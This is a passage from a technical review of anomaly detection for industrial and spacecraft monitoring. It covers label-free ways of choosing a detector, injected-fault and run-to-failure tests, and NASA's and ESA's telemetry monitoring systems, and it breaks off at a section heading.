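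A more elaborate version uses the HITS algorithm, which was designed to rank web pages. It gives more weight to detectors that assign high scores to the same observations as other heavily weighted detectors, and repeats the calculation until the weights converge.

Pseudo-label criteria construct provisional answers and grade each detector against them. One method averages all the detectors' rankings of the data, then rebuilds the average from a subset of rankings that agree well with it. The detector whose ranking is closest to the final average is selected. This method assumes that the average is roughly right, so a weakness shared by many detectors can distort the selection here too.

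### A comparison of 297 detectors

Ma and colleagues tested these criteria on 39 datasets with known outliers. They combined eight algorithms with various settings to get 297 candidate detectors and trained all of them on each dataset. They then used each criterion to choose one candidate without the labels, and compared the chosen detector's average precision with that of two baselines: a random choice from the 297 candidates and an isolation forest with random settings.

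| How the detector was chosen | Mean average precision | Significantly better than random choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.342 | – |
| Excess mass, computed on scores | 0.322 | No |
| IREOS | 0.335 | No |
| Best cluster-quality criteria | 0.354 | No |
| Pseudo-labels from an ensemble | 0.371 | Yes |
| HITS | 0.397 | Yes |
| Model centrality, best version | 0.404 | Yes |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 | Yes |

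None of the criteria designed specifically for choosing outlier detectors was significantly better than picking at random. The cluster-quality criteria failed even though they were given the number of outliers in each dataset. IREOS also took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

The methods based on agreement did better, but they require training 297 detectors, and none significantly outperformed a single isolation forest. There was room for improvement, because the isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best candidate on each dataset. Some other algorithm had higher average precision on 28 of the 39 datasets.

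The make-up of the pool may have helped the agreement methods. Isolation forests were the strongest family on average and also the largest, with 81 of the 297 candidates. A method that ranks candidates higher when they are similar to others could favour isolation forests simply because there are so many.

The study provides limited evidence about novelty detection for two reasons. The researchers trained the detectors on unlabelled data that included the outliers, not on nominal data. They also computed mass-volume and excess mass from the length of an interval of scores, not from a volume in the space of the variables. Multiplying every score by ten would change that length but not a volume in Goix's sense, so the poor result for excess mass is not a failed replication of Goix's experiment.

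Later work gives another reason to consider a simple default. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) scored each observation by the share of its variables that fell below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the nominal data. This rule ranked second of five detectors on a standard benchmark collection, and its differences from the other four, including recent deep-learning methods, were not statistically significant. The rule cannot detect a point in the middle of a ring of nominal data, where neither variable is extreme. Röchner and colleagues also judge that existing label-free selection methods offer "limited benefit".

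### AUCp and the share of healthy cases

A more promising approach combines nominal data with an unlabelled batch. In *AUCp*, Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026) treat every observation in the batch as anomalous, even though many are nominal, and compute an AUROC against the nominal data. They call the result pseudo-AUC, or AUCp.

The false labels do less harm than one might expect. Let ρ be the share of healthy cases in the batch. If a randomly chosen case is anomalous, it outscores a random nominal case with a probability equal to the true AUROC. If it is healthy, the comparison is a coin toss. Therefore

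AUCp = (1 − ρ) · AUROC + ρ · 0.5.

All the detectors are evaluated on the same batch, so ρ is the same for each. The detector with the highest AUCp therefore also has the highest AUROC, apart from chance variation, and can be chosen without knowing ρ.

Estimating a detector's AUROC from its AUCp requires knowing what fraction of the batch is healthy. An AUCp of 0.60 means an AUROC of 0.70 if half the batch is healthy, but 0.90 if three-quarters of it is. Siddiquee and colleagues suggest estimating this fraction with methods from research on partly labelled data, but these methods need their own assumptions.

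The formula also shows that AUCp barely distinguishes good detectors from bad ones when faults are rare. If 1% of a batch is faulty, a perfect detector has an AUCp of 0.505 and a useless one has an AUCp of 0.5. In a batch of 1,000 observations, the chance variation in AUCp has a standard deviation of about 0.009, which is larger than the 0.005 difference between the two detectors. In simulations by Siddiquee and colleagues, AUCp also falls towards 0.5 when faults are rare.

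In their experiments, between 39% and 70% of the cases were abnormal, far more than a power station would have. They used AUCp to choose which saved version of a network to keep from a single training run. For one network for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, AUCp had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true AUROC across the saved versions. The measure that earlier researchers had used, which measures how realistic the network's generated images look, had a correlation of about 0.5. On held-out scans, the average AUROC rose only from 0.642 to 0.655. A second network improved more, from 0.491 to 0.597.

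Siddiquee and colleagues compared AUCp with a stronger alternative, which was to choose the version with the best reconstruction error. They tested six autoencoders on seven sets of medical images. AUCp raised the AUROC by only about 0.01 on average across the 42 comparisons, and it sometimes led to a worse choice. In one headache experiment, the version chosen by AUCp had an AUROC of 0.863, while the one chosen by the measure of image realism had 0.912.

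AUCp relies on the healthy cases in the batch resembling the nominal data. If the nominal data come from winter and the batch from summer, a detector that responds strongly to temperature will have a high AUCp even if it misses every fault. Overfitting can also inflate AUCp. A detector that has memorised its training records may score every new observation higher than all of them, which yields an AUCp of 1. Siddiquee and colleagues argue that a large, representative training set prevents this, but comparing the batch with nominal data held out of training would be a more direct safeguard.

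### ARGOS and rare signals

Particle physicists have a similar problem with much rarer anomalies. They search huge numbers of ordinary collisions for a few that might reveal an unknown particle. Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, propose a criterion called ARGOS that looks only at the most anomalous events. It needs a background template, a sample of events that follow the distribution of ordinary ones, which plays the part of nominal data. If a threshold flags a share a of the template and a share b of the unlabelled data,

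ARGOS = b/√a − √a.

Suppose a turbine detector flags 1% of nominal readings and 1.3% of 10,000 independent new ones, giving 130 alarms where the owner would expect 100. The ARGOS value is 0.013/0.1 − 0.1 = 0.03. Multiplying it by √10,000 gives 3, the number of standard deviations by which the alarms exceed the expected count.

Hein and colleagues show why this tracks detection. If a fraction f of the new data is anomalous and the detector catches a share D of the anomalies, then, with a perfect template,

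ARGOS = f · (D/√a − √a).

At a given false-alarm rate, a detector with a higher ARGOS therefore has a higher detection rate. As with AUCp, one can choose between detectors without knowing f but can't calculate their accuracy. In the turbine example, the detection rate is 31% if 1% of the new readings are faulty and 61% if 0.5% are. Because the detection rate can't exceed 100%, the owner can conclude that at least about 0.3% are faulty, unless the excess is a chance fluctuation.

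The researchers tested ARGOS on simulated collisions by hiding different numbers of signal events among a million ordinary ones. They used ARGOS to choose network versions, settings and algorithms, and compared it with cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how well a classifier's probabilities fit the data. ARGOS generally led to better choices, especially when signals were rare. With one method, as the number of hidden events decreased, the detector's sensitivity (the highest value of D/√a) fell below 10 at about 900 events when they selected versions by cross-entropy, and at about 600 when they used ARGOS. Cross-entropy averages over all events, so the many ordinary ones dominate it.

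A flawed template can distort ARGOS values, just as a change of season can distort AUCp. If ordinary events differ from the template, a detector can raise its ARGOS value by recognising that difference. Hein and colleagues warn that this creates a bias towards worse templates. Researchers would have to solve this problem before using ARGOS to choose variables on real data. The experiments also used only one type of simulated signal.

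### Label-free selection for machine sounds

An annual contest in detecting faulty machines by their sound is the closest test to the turbine owner's problem. For each type of machine, contestants receive 990 normal recordings from one set of operating conditions and only ten from another. They must use a single threshold for both conditions. They can practise on labelled recordings, but only from other types of machine.

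Mkrtchian (2026), in *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration*, proposes a criterion that requires only the normal recordings. Mkrtchian holds out half of them, fits the detector to the rest, and measures how much the distribution of held-out scores differs between the two conditions. The method assumes that a detector with similar normal scores in both conditions will perform better on faults, because one threshold suits both.

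In the 2025 contest, this measure of balance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the final contest score across 45 versions of a detector. Labelled results from the practice machines had a rank correlation of only 0.06. Mkrtchian then repeated the test with 51 versions and included earlier contests. The correlations for balance were 0.54 for 2023, −0.10 for 2024 and 0.81 for 2025. Many versions were close variants of one another, and only the 2025 result was statistically reliable once this was taken into account.

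The criterion also has the weakness of the constant score. One version of the detector had well-balanced scores but could not detect faults, and selecting by balance alone picked it in both 2023 and 2024. Mkrtchian therefore added a veto that excludes the tenth of versions performing worst on the labelled practice machines. The full procedure therefore needs some examples of faults, though not from the machine to be monitored. The contest score in the table combines several AUROC-type measures on a scale up to 100.

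| How the version was chosen | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled results on practice machines | 62.2 | 57.6 | 55.8 |
| Balance alone | 47.6 | 47.5 | 61.1 |
| Balance with the veto | 63.5 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| Fixed default | 63.7 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Best version in hindsight | 64.1 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

The fixed default adjusts scores fully for the difference between conditions and involves no selection. It did slightly better than balance with the veto in two of the three years, and Mkrtchian recommends it when nothing is known about the new machines. A sensible default was also hard to beat in the study by Ma and colleagues.

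Röchner and colleagues suggest choosing detectors by their results on labelled data from applications with similar requirements, since no label-free method offers a comparable basis. But results on the practice machines barely predicted results on the contest machines in any of the three years, even though both groups shared a task, a data format and a set of rules. When Mkrtchian used a different audio network on the 2025 data, however, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.84. Results from similar applications can be a good guide, but an owner cannot tell in advance whether they will be.

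### Label-free criteria and severity

Choosing a detector without labels, even perfectly, would identify only the one that best separates anomalies from normal cases. In the earlier example, swapping the scores of a dead thermometer and a failing vane left the AUROC unchanged. The swap would not change AUCp either, or ARGOS at any threshold. Mass-volume and excess-mass curves do not use faults, and squaring every positive score would not change them.

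IREOS and the cluster-quality criteria take the size of the scores into account, but they favour isolated observations and wide gaps, which don't necessarily indicate harm. Röchner and colleagues criticise ordinary benchmarks for relying on ranking measures that can miss severity. Label-free criteria have the same limitation when they are used to reproduce those measures, and the studies described here judged them by how well they identified detectors that separate anomalies from normal cases.

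## Injected faults and run-to-failure records

Engineers can test whether larger faults get higher scores without waiting for labelled faults. They can add disturbances of known size to nominal data, or run machines until they fail and check whether the score rises over time.

### Disturbances of known size

The engineer starts with nominal records that played no part in training the detector or setting its threshold. Common disturbances are an offset (a constant added to a sensor's readings), a drift (an offset that grows with time), extra noise, and a lost signal. The German space centre, for example, injects anomalies to test its monitoring. The test has four steps:

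1. Choose a disturbance and several sizes.
2. Apply every size to copies of the same records, so that nothing else differs between them.
3. Score all the copies and plot the average score against the size.
4. Find the smallest size that the detector flags reliably, say 90% of the time, at the chosen false-alarm rate.

In the earlier example, the machine has two sensors whose healthy readings are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. The detector scores each pair of readings by its squared Mahalanobis distance and flags scores above 9.21, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The engineer adds an offset to the second sensor only.

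| Offset, in standard deviations | Average score | Share of readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8.3 | 36% |
| 2 | 13.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 27.0 | 98% |

The smallest detectable offset, by the 90% standard, is about 2.5 standard deviations. If the sensor drifted by 0.1 standard deviations a day, its offset would take about 25 days to reach that level.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well the scores follow the sizes:

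ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of levels and d is the difference between a level's rank by size and its rank by score. Here the ranks agree and ρ is 1. If another detector gave the five levels average scores of 2.0, 3.1, 2.8, 4.0 and 3.9, four ranks would be off by one and ρ would be 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Individual scores overlap a lot even when their averages differ. A single reading with an offset of 2 outscores one with an offset of 1.5 only about 70% of the time. The last column shows that the share of readings flagged rises with the offset, so an operator can get a graded measure by counting flags over many readings. But nearly every reading is already flagged at an offset of 3, so the count can't distinguish that offset from one of 30, while the score can.

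The test works less well across different kinds of disturbance. An offset of 2 on both sensors raises the average score only to 6.4, because healthy readings often rise together. If the second sensor dies and constantly reports its usual average, the detector flags 7% of readings and the average score is 2.8, which is lower than for an offset of one standard deviation. A detector can therefore pass the test for each kind of disturbance separately and still rank a harmless offset above a dead sensor.

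### Engineered faults in vehicle sounds

Engineered faults can also help in choosing a detector. Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection*, used them to detect faulty sounds inside electric cars. They synthesised healthy sounds from real recordings, adding random variation to imitate differences between cars leaving a factory. They then trained 28 autoencoder designs on 400 of these sounds, each converted to a spectrogram, which shows loudness at each frequency and motor speed.

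To choose a design, they altered 100 other healthy sounds by adding 12 to 30 decibels along a narrow line of the spectrogram. The line followed one motor speed, one frequency, or one multiple of the motor's rotation rate. They selected the design with the highest AUROC for separating the altered sounds from healthy ones. They compared this with the common alternative of selecting the design with the lowest reconstruction error on healthy sounds.

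The five faults in the final test were not used to make the choice. Acoustics experts judged the faults realistic and determined how loud each had to be before they could hear it. The table gives the AUROC for each way of choosing.

| Fault | Lowest reconstruction error | Average of all 28 designs | Engineered faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational imbalance | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Modulation (closely spaced tones) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
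| Whine | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Wind noise | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Electrical switching noise | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| All five together | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Choosing a design using the engineered faults gave the same result as using the true fault labels. With 200 or 800 training sounds instead of 400, the chosen design's overall AUROC was within 0.01 of the best design's. Choosing by reconstruction error did worse than choosing at random. This method tended to select the shallowest kind of network, which probably compressed the sounds too little.

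None of the candidates detected modulation well, so a good choice among them could not make up for this weakness. Kunte and colleagues attribute it partly to how faint modulation is and how little of the spectrogram it changes.

This is strong evidence against choosing by reconstruction error, but weaker evidence that engineered faults predict performance on real ones. The five test faults were also synthetic, and four of them add or amplify sound along lines in the spectrogram, much as the engineered faults do. Whine, for example, amplifies the 16th multiple of the motor's rotation rate, one of the lines the engineered faults could alter. The exception is wind noise, which covers 16% to 33% of the spectrogram, but even the average design detected it with an AUROC of 0.91.

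The same data could also show whether the scores are graded, because the loudness of each fault varied over a known range of 12 decibels. Kunte and colleagues report the AUROC for each type of fault, which doesn't show whether louder faults scored higher. Reconstruction error's bias towards large defects would skew a comparison between types, since even faint wind noise covers far more of the spectrogram than a loud whine, which affects at most 0.16% of it.

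### Combining several tests

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) compared injected anomalies with prediction error and agreement between detectors as signals for choosing a detector. They injected nine kinds of anomaly, one at a time, into copies of each record. Some imitate common sensor problems. "Wander" adds a drift, "noise" adds random variation, and "cutoff" replaces a stretch of the signal with noise around a constant. Others reverse a stretch, rescale it, or change its speed.

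They chose among 19 detectors on ten datasets and judged the choice by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at the best threshold. The table shows on how many datasets each method was significantly better or worse than a random choice, and on how many it was significantly worse than the best detector in hindsight.

| How the detector was chosen | Better than random | Worse than random | Worse than the best detector |
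|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (mean squared) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement with five nearest detectors | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Injected spikes | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Injected changes of scale | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Best combination of tests | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Labels on a fifth of the data | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The best combination was never significantly worse than choosing with labels, and on one dataset it was significantly better. But choosing with labels was a modest standard here, since it beat a random choice on only four of the ten datasets. The combination also relied partly on labels, because Goswami and colleagues used them to find the five injection tests that worked best overall, then combined only those five. This left prediction error and agreement between detectors out of the final combination. When each was compared with a random choice, the combination did no better than the scale test alone.

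*RAMSeS* (Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on borderline cases. One test trains a neural network to generate points that are hard to classify as normal or anomalous. A second adds noise close to the usual level of variation, and a third injects anomalies of varying size at random places. Another component repeatedly tries detectors on injected anomalies and increasingly favours those that have done well. The system also combines several detectors.

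RAMSeS had an average F1 of 0.83 on a varied collection of 250 time series, compared with 0.66 for the method of Goswami and colleagues. On server data, RAMSeS scored 0.89 and the other method 0.80, and on water-pump data both scored 0.86. These results are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much the injection tests contributed. In a separate comparison on pump data, selecting a single detector gave an average F1 of 0.55, while combining detectors gave 0.78.

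The test with near-normal noise is flawed because its anomalous and normal points are almost indistinguishable. It draws noise with a standard deviation between 0.95 and 1.05 times the local one and labels a point anomalous only if this factor is above 1. With a single sensor, even a detector given the local standard deviation would rank a random anomalous point above a random normal one only about 52% of the time.

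### Faults the tester did not imagine

The main objection to all these tests is that they may favour a detector suited to the faults the tester imagined. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* adds that some defects are difficult to replicate, and that an engineer must already know a defect's type to make it on purpose. A turbine owner who injects offsets may choose a detector that responds strongly to offsets but misses a broken correlation.

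Abdelmaksoud and colleagues give an example in which the tests misled them. On one pump record, their tests led them to select a local outlier factor detector. The pump then failed, and its flow fell from 32 to 3.2 litres a minute. The selected detector missed the failure and had an F1 of 0.52, while the combination of detectors reached 0.87. (Elsewhere they report about 0.88 for single detectors selected on the same record, so the example may come from a different run.)

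One reply is that RAMSeS never trains its detectors on the altered data, which prevents them from memorising the injected anomalies but doesn't make those anomalies resemble real faults. Another is to use many different tests. Goswami and colleagues prove that combining more tests makes a wrong choice less likely, provided that each test is better than chance and their errors are independent. Tests that all overlook the same kind of fault would not have independent errors.

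Knowledge of the machine is a better guide to which faults to inject. Goswami and colleagues found that injected speed changes and cutoffs worked well on breathing data, where slowed breathing can be a sign of sleep apnoea. Injected noise worked well on air temperatures, probably because the anomalies there imitated failing sensors. This knowledge helps with faults that experts expect, but a novelty detector should also catch unexpected ones.

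Choosing a design by its results on a real fault can mislead in the same way. With only 200 training sounds, the design that Kunte and colleagues chose by its results on rotational imbalance detected whine with an AUROC of 0.72, while the design they chose using engineered faults reached 0.96. A varied set of engineered faults can therefore be a better guide than one known fault.

Independent evidence on automatic detector selection is discouraging. In *TSB-AutoAD*, Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025) tested 70 variants of methods for selecting, combining or generating detectors, including selection by injected anomalies. More than half did no better than choosing a detector at random, and only 10% beat choosing one using labels on part of the data. The results cover many approaches besides injection, so they don't show that injection fails.

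Injected-fault tests give the strongest evidence when a detector fails them. If it barely reacts to a large offset on an important sensor, the owner has good reason to reject it, whatever other faults may occur. A pass is evidence only that the detector responds to the kinds and sizes of disturbance tested.

### Criteria for a health indicator

Run-to-failure records avoid this objection because the tester doesn't choose how the damage appears in the data. In failure prediction, a health indicator is a number that tracks a machine's condition. *Identifying Optimal Prognostic Parameters from Data* (Coble and Hines, 2009) defines three criteria for a good health indicator, each ideally between 0 and 1.

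**Monotonicity** measures how consistently the indicator moves in one direction. It is the absolute difference between the share of steps that go up and the share that go down, averaged over machines. An indicator with values 1, 2, 3, 2, 5 and 6 has four steps up and one down, so its monotonicity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

**Prognosability** measures whether different machines fail at similar values:

exp(−(standard deviation of the values at failure) / (average change from start to failure)).

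If three machines' scores start at 1 and reach 8, 10 and 12 at failure, the standard deviation of the failure scores is 2, the average change is 9, and the prognosability is e^(−2/9) = 0.80. Because the failure scores are close together, an operator can set a sensible score limit for repair. If they were widely scattered, the same score could mean imminent failure on one machine and years of remaining life on another.

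**Trendability** measures whether the indicator follows a similar curve on every machine. For each machine, Coble and Hines add the share of steps that go up to the share of places where the curve bends upwards. Trendability is 1 minus the standard deviation of these sums.

Other researchers use "trendability" to mean the correlation between the indicator and operating time. *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction* (2025) uses the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, and *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) uses Spearman's. If an indicator rises linearly on one machine and falls linearly on another, the first measure is 1 for both, but Coble and Hines's definition gives a low value because the curves differ.

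Coble and Hines justify monotonicity by assuming that machines don't heal themselves, though they note that batteries can partly recover when idle. They also advise smoothing the data first, because noise has a large effect. If a score rises by 0.1 per step, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, it rises by ten times the noise level over 100 steps. But only 53% of the individual steps go up, so its monotonicity is about 0.06. A reported monotonicity therefore depends partly on how much the researchers smoothed the scores.

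Small samples are another difficulty. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) uses run-to-failure data from only five bearings per operating condition. The paper describes this as too few to assess prognosability or trendability, so it relies on monotonicity and smoothness. It also treats perfect monotonicity as unrealistic, because changing surroundings and unknown inputs make the indicator fluctuate.

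### Engines trained on healthy data

The best-known engine records come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that run until they fail. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life*, Thil, Read and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on healthy data from these engines and computed five indicators as the engines wore out. Four compare the network's internal response to a reading with its response to the reconstruction of that reading, either across the encoder or only in its compressed ("latent") layer. The fifth measures the network's uncertainty.

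They then trained another model to predict each engine's remaining life from an indicator. The table gives their results for engines with two possible faults and one operating condition. The error is the root-mean-square error in flight cycles, so lower is better.

| Indicator | Monotonicity | Prognosability | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.62 | 31.2 |
| Encoder, plain distance | 0.82 | 0.77 | 27.6 |
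| Encoder, distance scaled by variance | 0.42 | 0.15 | 16.4 |
| Latent layer, plain distance | 0.71 | 0.33 | 21.7 |
| Latent layer, distance scaled by variance | 0.31 | 0.63 | 24.1 |

The indicator with the lowest prognosability gave the best predictions. Across the five indicators, the rank correlation with accuracy is −0.7 for prognosability and −0.3 for monotonicity. For the simplest engines, with one fault and one condition, the correlations are −0.3 and 0. Five indicators are too few to establish a negative relation, but these results give no evidence that the criteria identify the most informative score.

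Thil and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge indicators by how well they predict remaining life. That is a good test of how much information a score contains, but the prediction model was trained on engines that had already failed, so it can use a score that falls before it rises, or that means different things at different levels. An operator who watches a single score without such a model needs it to rise with damage, which is closer to what monotonicity measures.

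On the simplest engines, a combination of indicators reduced the error to 11.2 cycles, compared with 18.3 to 21.6 for single indicators. This was about equal to the best published result. The individual indicators evidently contained different information about wear.

A good score can also have low monotonicity. Damage in C-MAPSS grows slowly at first and then exponentially, and many researchers cap remaining life at 125 cycles because they assume there is little wear to detect earlier in an engine's life. A score that correctly stays flat for the first half of an engine's life and rises steadily in the second half has a monotonicity of 0.5.

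In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) also trained only on data from the healthy part of each engine's life. Their system raises an alert when reconstruction error stays high, and they report high recall and few false alarms under several operating conditions. These results are evidence for the binary flag, but they do not establish that the error keeps rising as the damage grows after the first alert.

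Choosing the healthy part of a record is easier in research than in service. A researcher who knows when an engine failed can train on the beginning of its life, but the owner of a working turbine doesn't know whether its first recorded year is 5% of its life or 50%.

### Ageing and operating conditions

A rising score may reflect the passage of time instead of damage. Suppose three engines fail after 180, 200 and 220 flights, and the score is just the number of flights so far. Its monotonicity and trendability are both 1, by any of the definitions above, and its prognosability is e^(−20/200) = 0.90. These are excellent results on all three criteria, although the score would be the same for a damaged engine and a sound one of the same age. A slowly drifting sensor, or harmless ageing that never leads to failure, could produce similar results.

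Operating conditions can have the same effect. Suppose a turbine's exhaust gets two degrees hotter for each percentage point of load, and wear eventually adds ten degrees. If the operator raises the load from 60% to 90% over a year, the exhaust warms by 60 degrees without any wear. A detector trained on the early months would give steadily higher scores to a healthy turbine.

Sánchez and colleagues therefore use regression to remove the effect of operating conditions before training the autoencoder. For the turbine, this means predicting the exhaust temperature from the load and scoring only the difference between the measured and predicted temperatures. The correction is reliable only for loads that the healthy data cover. Fitting the regression to data from the turbine's whole life would cover more loads, but if load and wear rose together, it would also remove part of the effect of wear,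 which the detector would then miss.

Comparing a failing turbine with a healthy one of the same age and under the same load helps separate the effects of damage from those of age. If the score tracks damage, it should rise for the failing turbine and stay low for the healthy one. Replacing a worn part should also lower the score, which would not happen if the score depended only on operating hours. To learn whether higher scores correspond to greater damage, engineers would have to stop the machine at intervals and measure the wear directly.

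## Monitoring systems in use

Flight engineers cannot periodically stop a satellite to measure its wear, so they have only telemetry, the measurements it sends to the ground. Most of their automatic alarms compare each measurement with fixed upper and lower limits. Space agencies have also used novelty detectors in daily operations since at least 2009, and some of the engineers involved have described what happened when operators received the results.

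### NASA's Inductive Monitoring System

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) learns which values occur together when a machine runs normally. Iverson, in *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, describes how it works. Each record is a list of related measurements, such as pressures, valve positions and temperatures. Each cluster is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for every measurement. The software builds the clusters from nominal records:

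1. The first record becomes the first cluster.
2. For each later record, the software finds the nearest cluster.
3. If the record lies outside that cluster but within a distance chosen by the user, the software widens the cluster to include it.
4. If the record is further away, it starts a new cluster.

Monitoring has two modes. The strict mode flags any record that falls outside every box. The distance mode gives each record a deviation score, which is its distance from the nearest box. The strict mode is faster. Early applications processed 1,000 records a second in strict mode and 50 in distance mode, although the distance mode processed more than 5,000 a second on space shuttle data.

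A raw distance means little to an operator, so Iverson converts it to a scale from 0 to 100. Engineers first run nominal records that played no part in training through the detector, and compute the standard deviation σ₀ of their distances. The score for a distance x is then

100 × (1 − e^(−x²/2σ²)),

with σ set so that a distance of 2σ₀ scores about 20, the suggested caution level. This makes σ about three times σ₀. A distance of 4σ₀ scores 59 and one of 10σ₀ scores 99.6, so the scale hardly distinguishes between very large deviations.

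Nominal data alone are not enough to estimate the probability of a fault, although Iverson describes the score as the likelihood that the data are anomalous. Iverson expects about 96% of nominal readings to stay below the caution level, so a healthy machine with one reading a second would exceed it about 3,500 times a day.

### The Columbia analysis

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch and breached its heat shield. According to Iverson, mission controllers saw the first sign of damage in the telemetry 17 days later, when a brake line warmed slightly about seven minutes before the shuttle broke up.

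After the accident, Iverson trained IMS on ten earlier Columbia flights, with a separate model for each wing. Each wing had four temperature sensors, and Iverson expressed three of the temperatures relative to the fourth because the weather differed between launches. On the last flight, both wings had fairly low scores until shortly after the foam strike. The left wing's score then rose well above the caution level and reached nearly three times the right wing's, which stayed well below that level. Scores in this range grow roughly with the square of the distance, measured in units of σ₀, so a score three times as high means a distance less than twice as large.

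The analysis shows that the temperatures changed soon after the strike in a way that mission control's tools had not revealed. The comparison with the right wing makes this more convincing, because that wing went through the same launch in the same weather. But Iverson knew which flight had failed, which wing was damaged and when the foam hit, and this is only one case. Even if the left wing's highest score exceeded those of all ten earlier flights, its conformal p-value would be 1/11, or about 9%.

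Controllers would also need to know how often a healthy flight crosses the caution level. Iverson estimated σ₀ by scoring each earlier flight with models trained on the others, but does not report how many of those flights crossed the caution level. Controllers could not have determined from the score that the damage was fatal.

### Space Station consoles and complaints about IMS

NASA later installed IMS in the control room of the International Space Station. *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012) describes its use on the four large gyroscopes that control the station's orientation, some of which had already worn out. Once a second, the software compares 13 values from each gyroscope with a model of that gyroscope's normal behaviour. Controllers see a plot of the distance from the model and get an alert if it becomes large.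 The software also calculates how much each measurement contributed to the distance.

A version for the station's cooling system has run since June 2009. NASA reports that Boeing's cooling engineers requested the software after a demonstration, which suggests they found it useful. However, Iverson and colleagues do not say in their description how many faults it found on the station or how many false alarms it raised.

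For the test rocket Ares I-X, which had no flight history, IMS was trained on data from similar space shuttle equipment. All the anomalies it found were differences between the two vehicles, and nothing had failed. IMS also monitored the fuelling of a shuttle, but no significant fault occurred, so the trial could not show whether IMS would have detected one. In a prototype space habitat in the Arizona desert, IMS detected a data network failure within its first day of operation. The operators had not noticed the failure until they were told about the result. This is stronger evidence than the Columbia analysis because nobody knew about the failure beforehand, but it is only one fault.

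Engineers can make the IMS score reflect severity to some extent by giving critical measurements more weight. A small change in an important pressure then raises the score more than a small change in the surrounding temperature. The weights depend on the engineers' knowledge, as do the angles they choose for an isolation forest's cuts.

Banerjee, Kraemer and Solano, in *Particle Filtering for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Anomalies in Rocket Engine Tests*, say that systems like IMS have proved "hyper-sensitive", but they give no data for this and were proposing a rival method. They do cite a specific case involving other software, in which two detectors flagged four anomalies in rocket test data and experts thought none was real.

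NASA has since built an add-on, the Meta Monitoring System, to help people interpret the scores. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs (2022) explains that many detectors leave interpretation to an expert, and that the task is often difficult and can lead to false alarms. The add-on learns one probability distribution for the scores of nominal data and another for the scores of anomalous data, then calculates how probable each new score is under both. Learning the second distribution requires examples of anomalies. According to NASA's *Meta Monitoring System (MMS)*, the add-on also helps to determine whether unusual behaviour is passing or systemic.

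Iverson later developed ODVEC, which reports deviations in standard units. According to a Tech Briefs article, this makes its output easier to interpret than IMS's output, which varies with features of each system's model.

### The European Space Agency's novelty detector

The European Space Agency (ESA) distinguishes new behaviour from anomalies. Martínez Heras and Donati (2014), in *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection*, write that behaviour unlike the nominal data is either an anomaly or a new kind of normal behaviour, and that flight engineers must decide which. ESA's *Novelty Detection* summarises a detection as "What is happening today in parameter P never happened before."

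The detector summarises each telemetry parameter over a fixed period, such as one orbit, by its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. A method derived from the local outlier factor compares these four numbers with those from nominal periods and gives a score between 0 and 1. Martínez Heras and Donati interpret this score as the probability that the behaviour is new. They calculate it with 10, 20 and 30 neighbours and keep the lowest result to reduce false alarms. They prefer this scale to the IMS distance because engineers can't tell from that distance when to start investigating. Unlike IMS, their detector examines each parameter separately, so it cannot find a broken relation between two of them.

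A novelty detector checked about 2,000 parameters of XMM-Newton, an orbiting X-ray telescope, every day and gave engineers a list sorted by score. Martínez Heras and Donati tested it on an XMM-Newton thermostat that had failed in 2009. The thermostat began to switch at the wrong temperatures in mid-May but did not trigger a limit alarm until 13 July. A detector trained on data from January to March found the change two months before the alarm. During part of that time, the temperature varied less than usual and stayed further inside its limits, so a score that measured closeness to the limits would have fallen as the fault developed.

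This test also used a fault that engineers already understood, and Martínez Heras and Donati do not report how many healthy parameters scored as high in those months. A second test detected friction in a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft. It compared data from May 2010 with data from May 2005, so harmless ageing could explain part of the difference. Users valued how few false alarms they received, but the article gives no figure.

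Engineers can also use ESA's tool to confirm that a planned manoeuvre had the intended effect. They use the recent past as the nominal data and expect high scores for the parameters that the manoeuvre should have changed.

### ATHMoS at the German Space Operations Center

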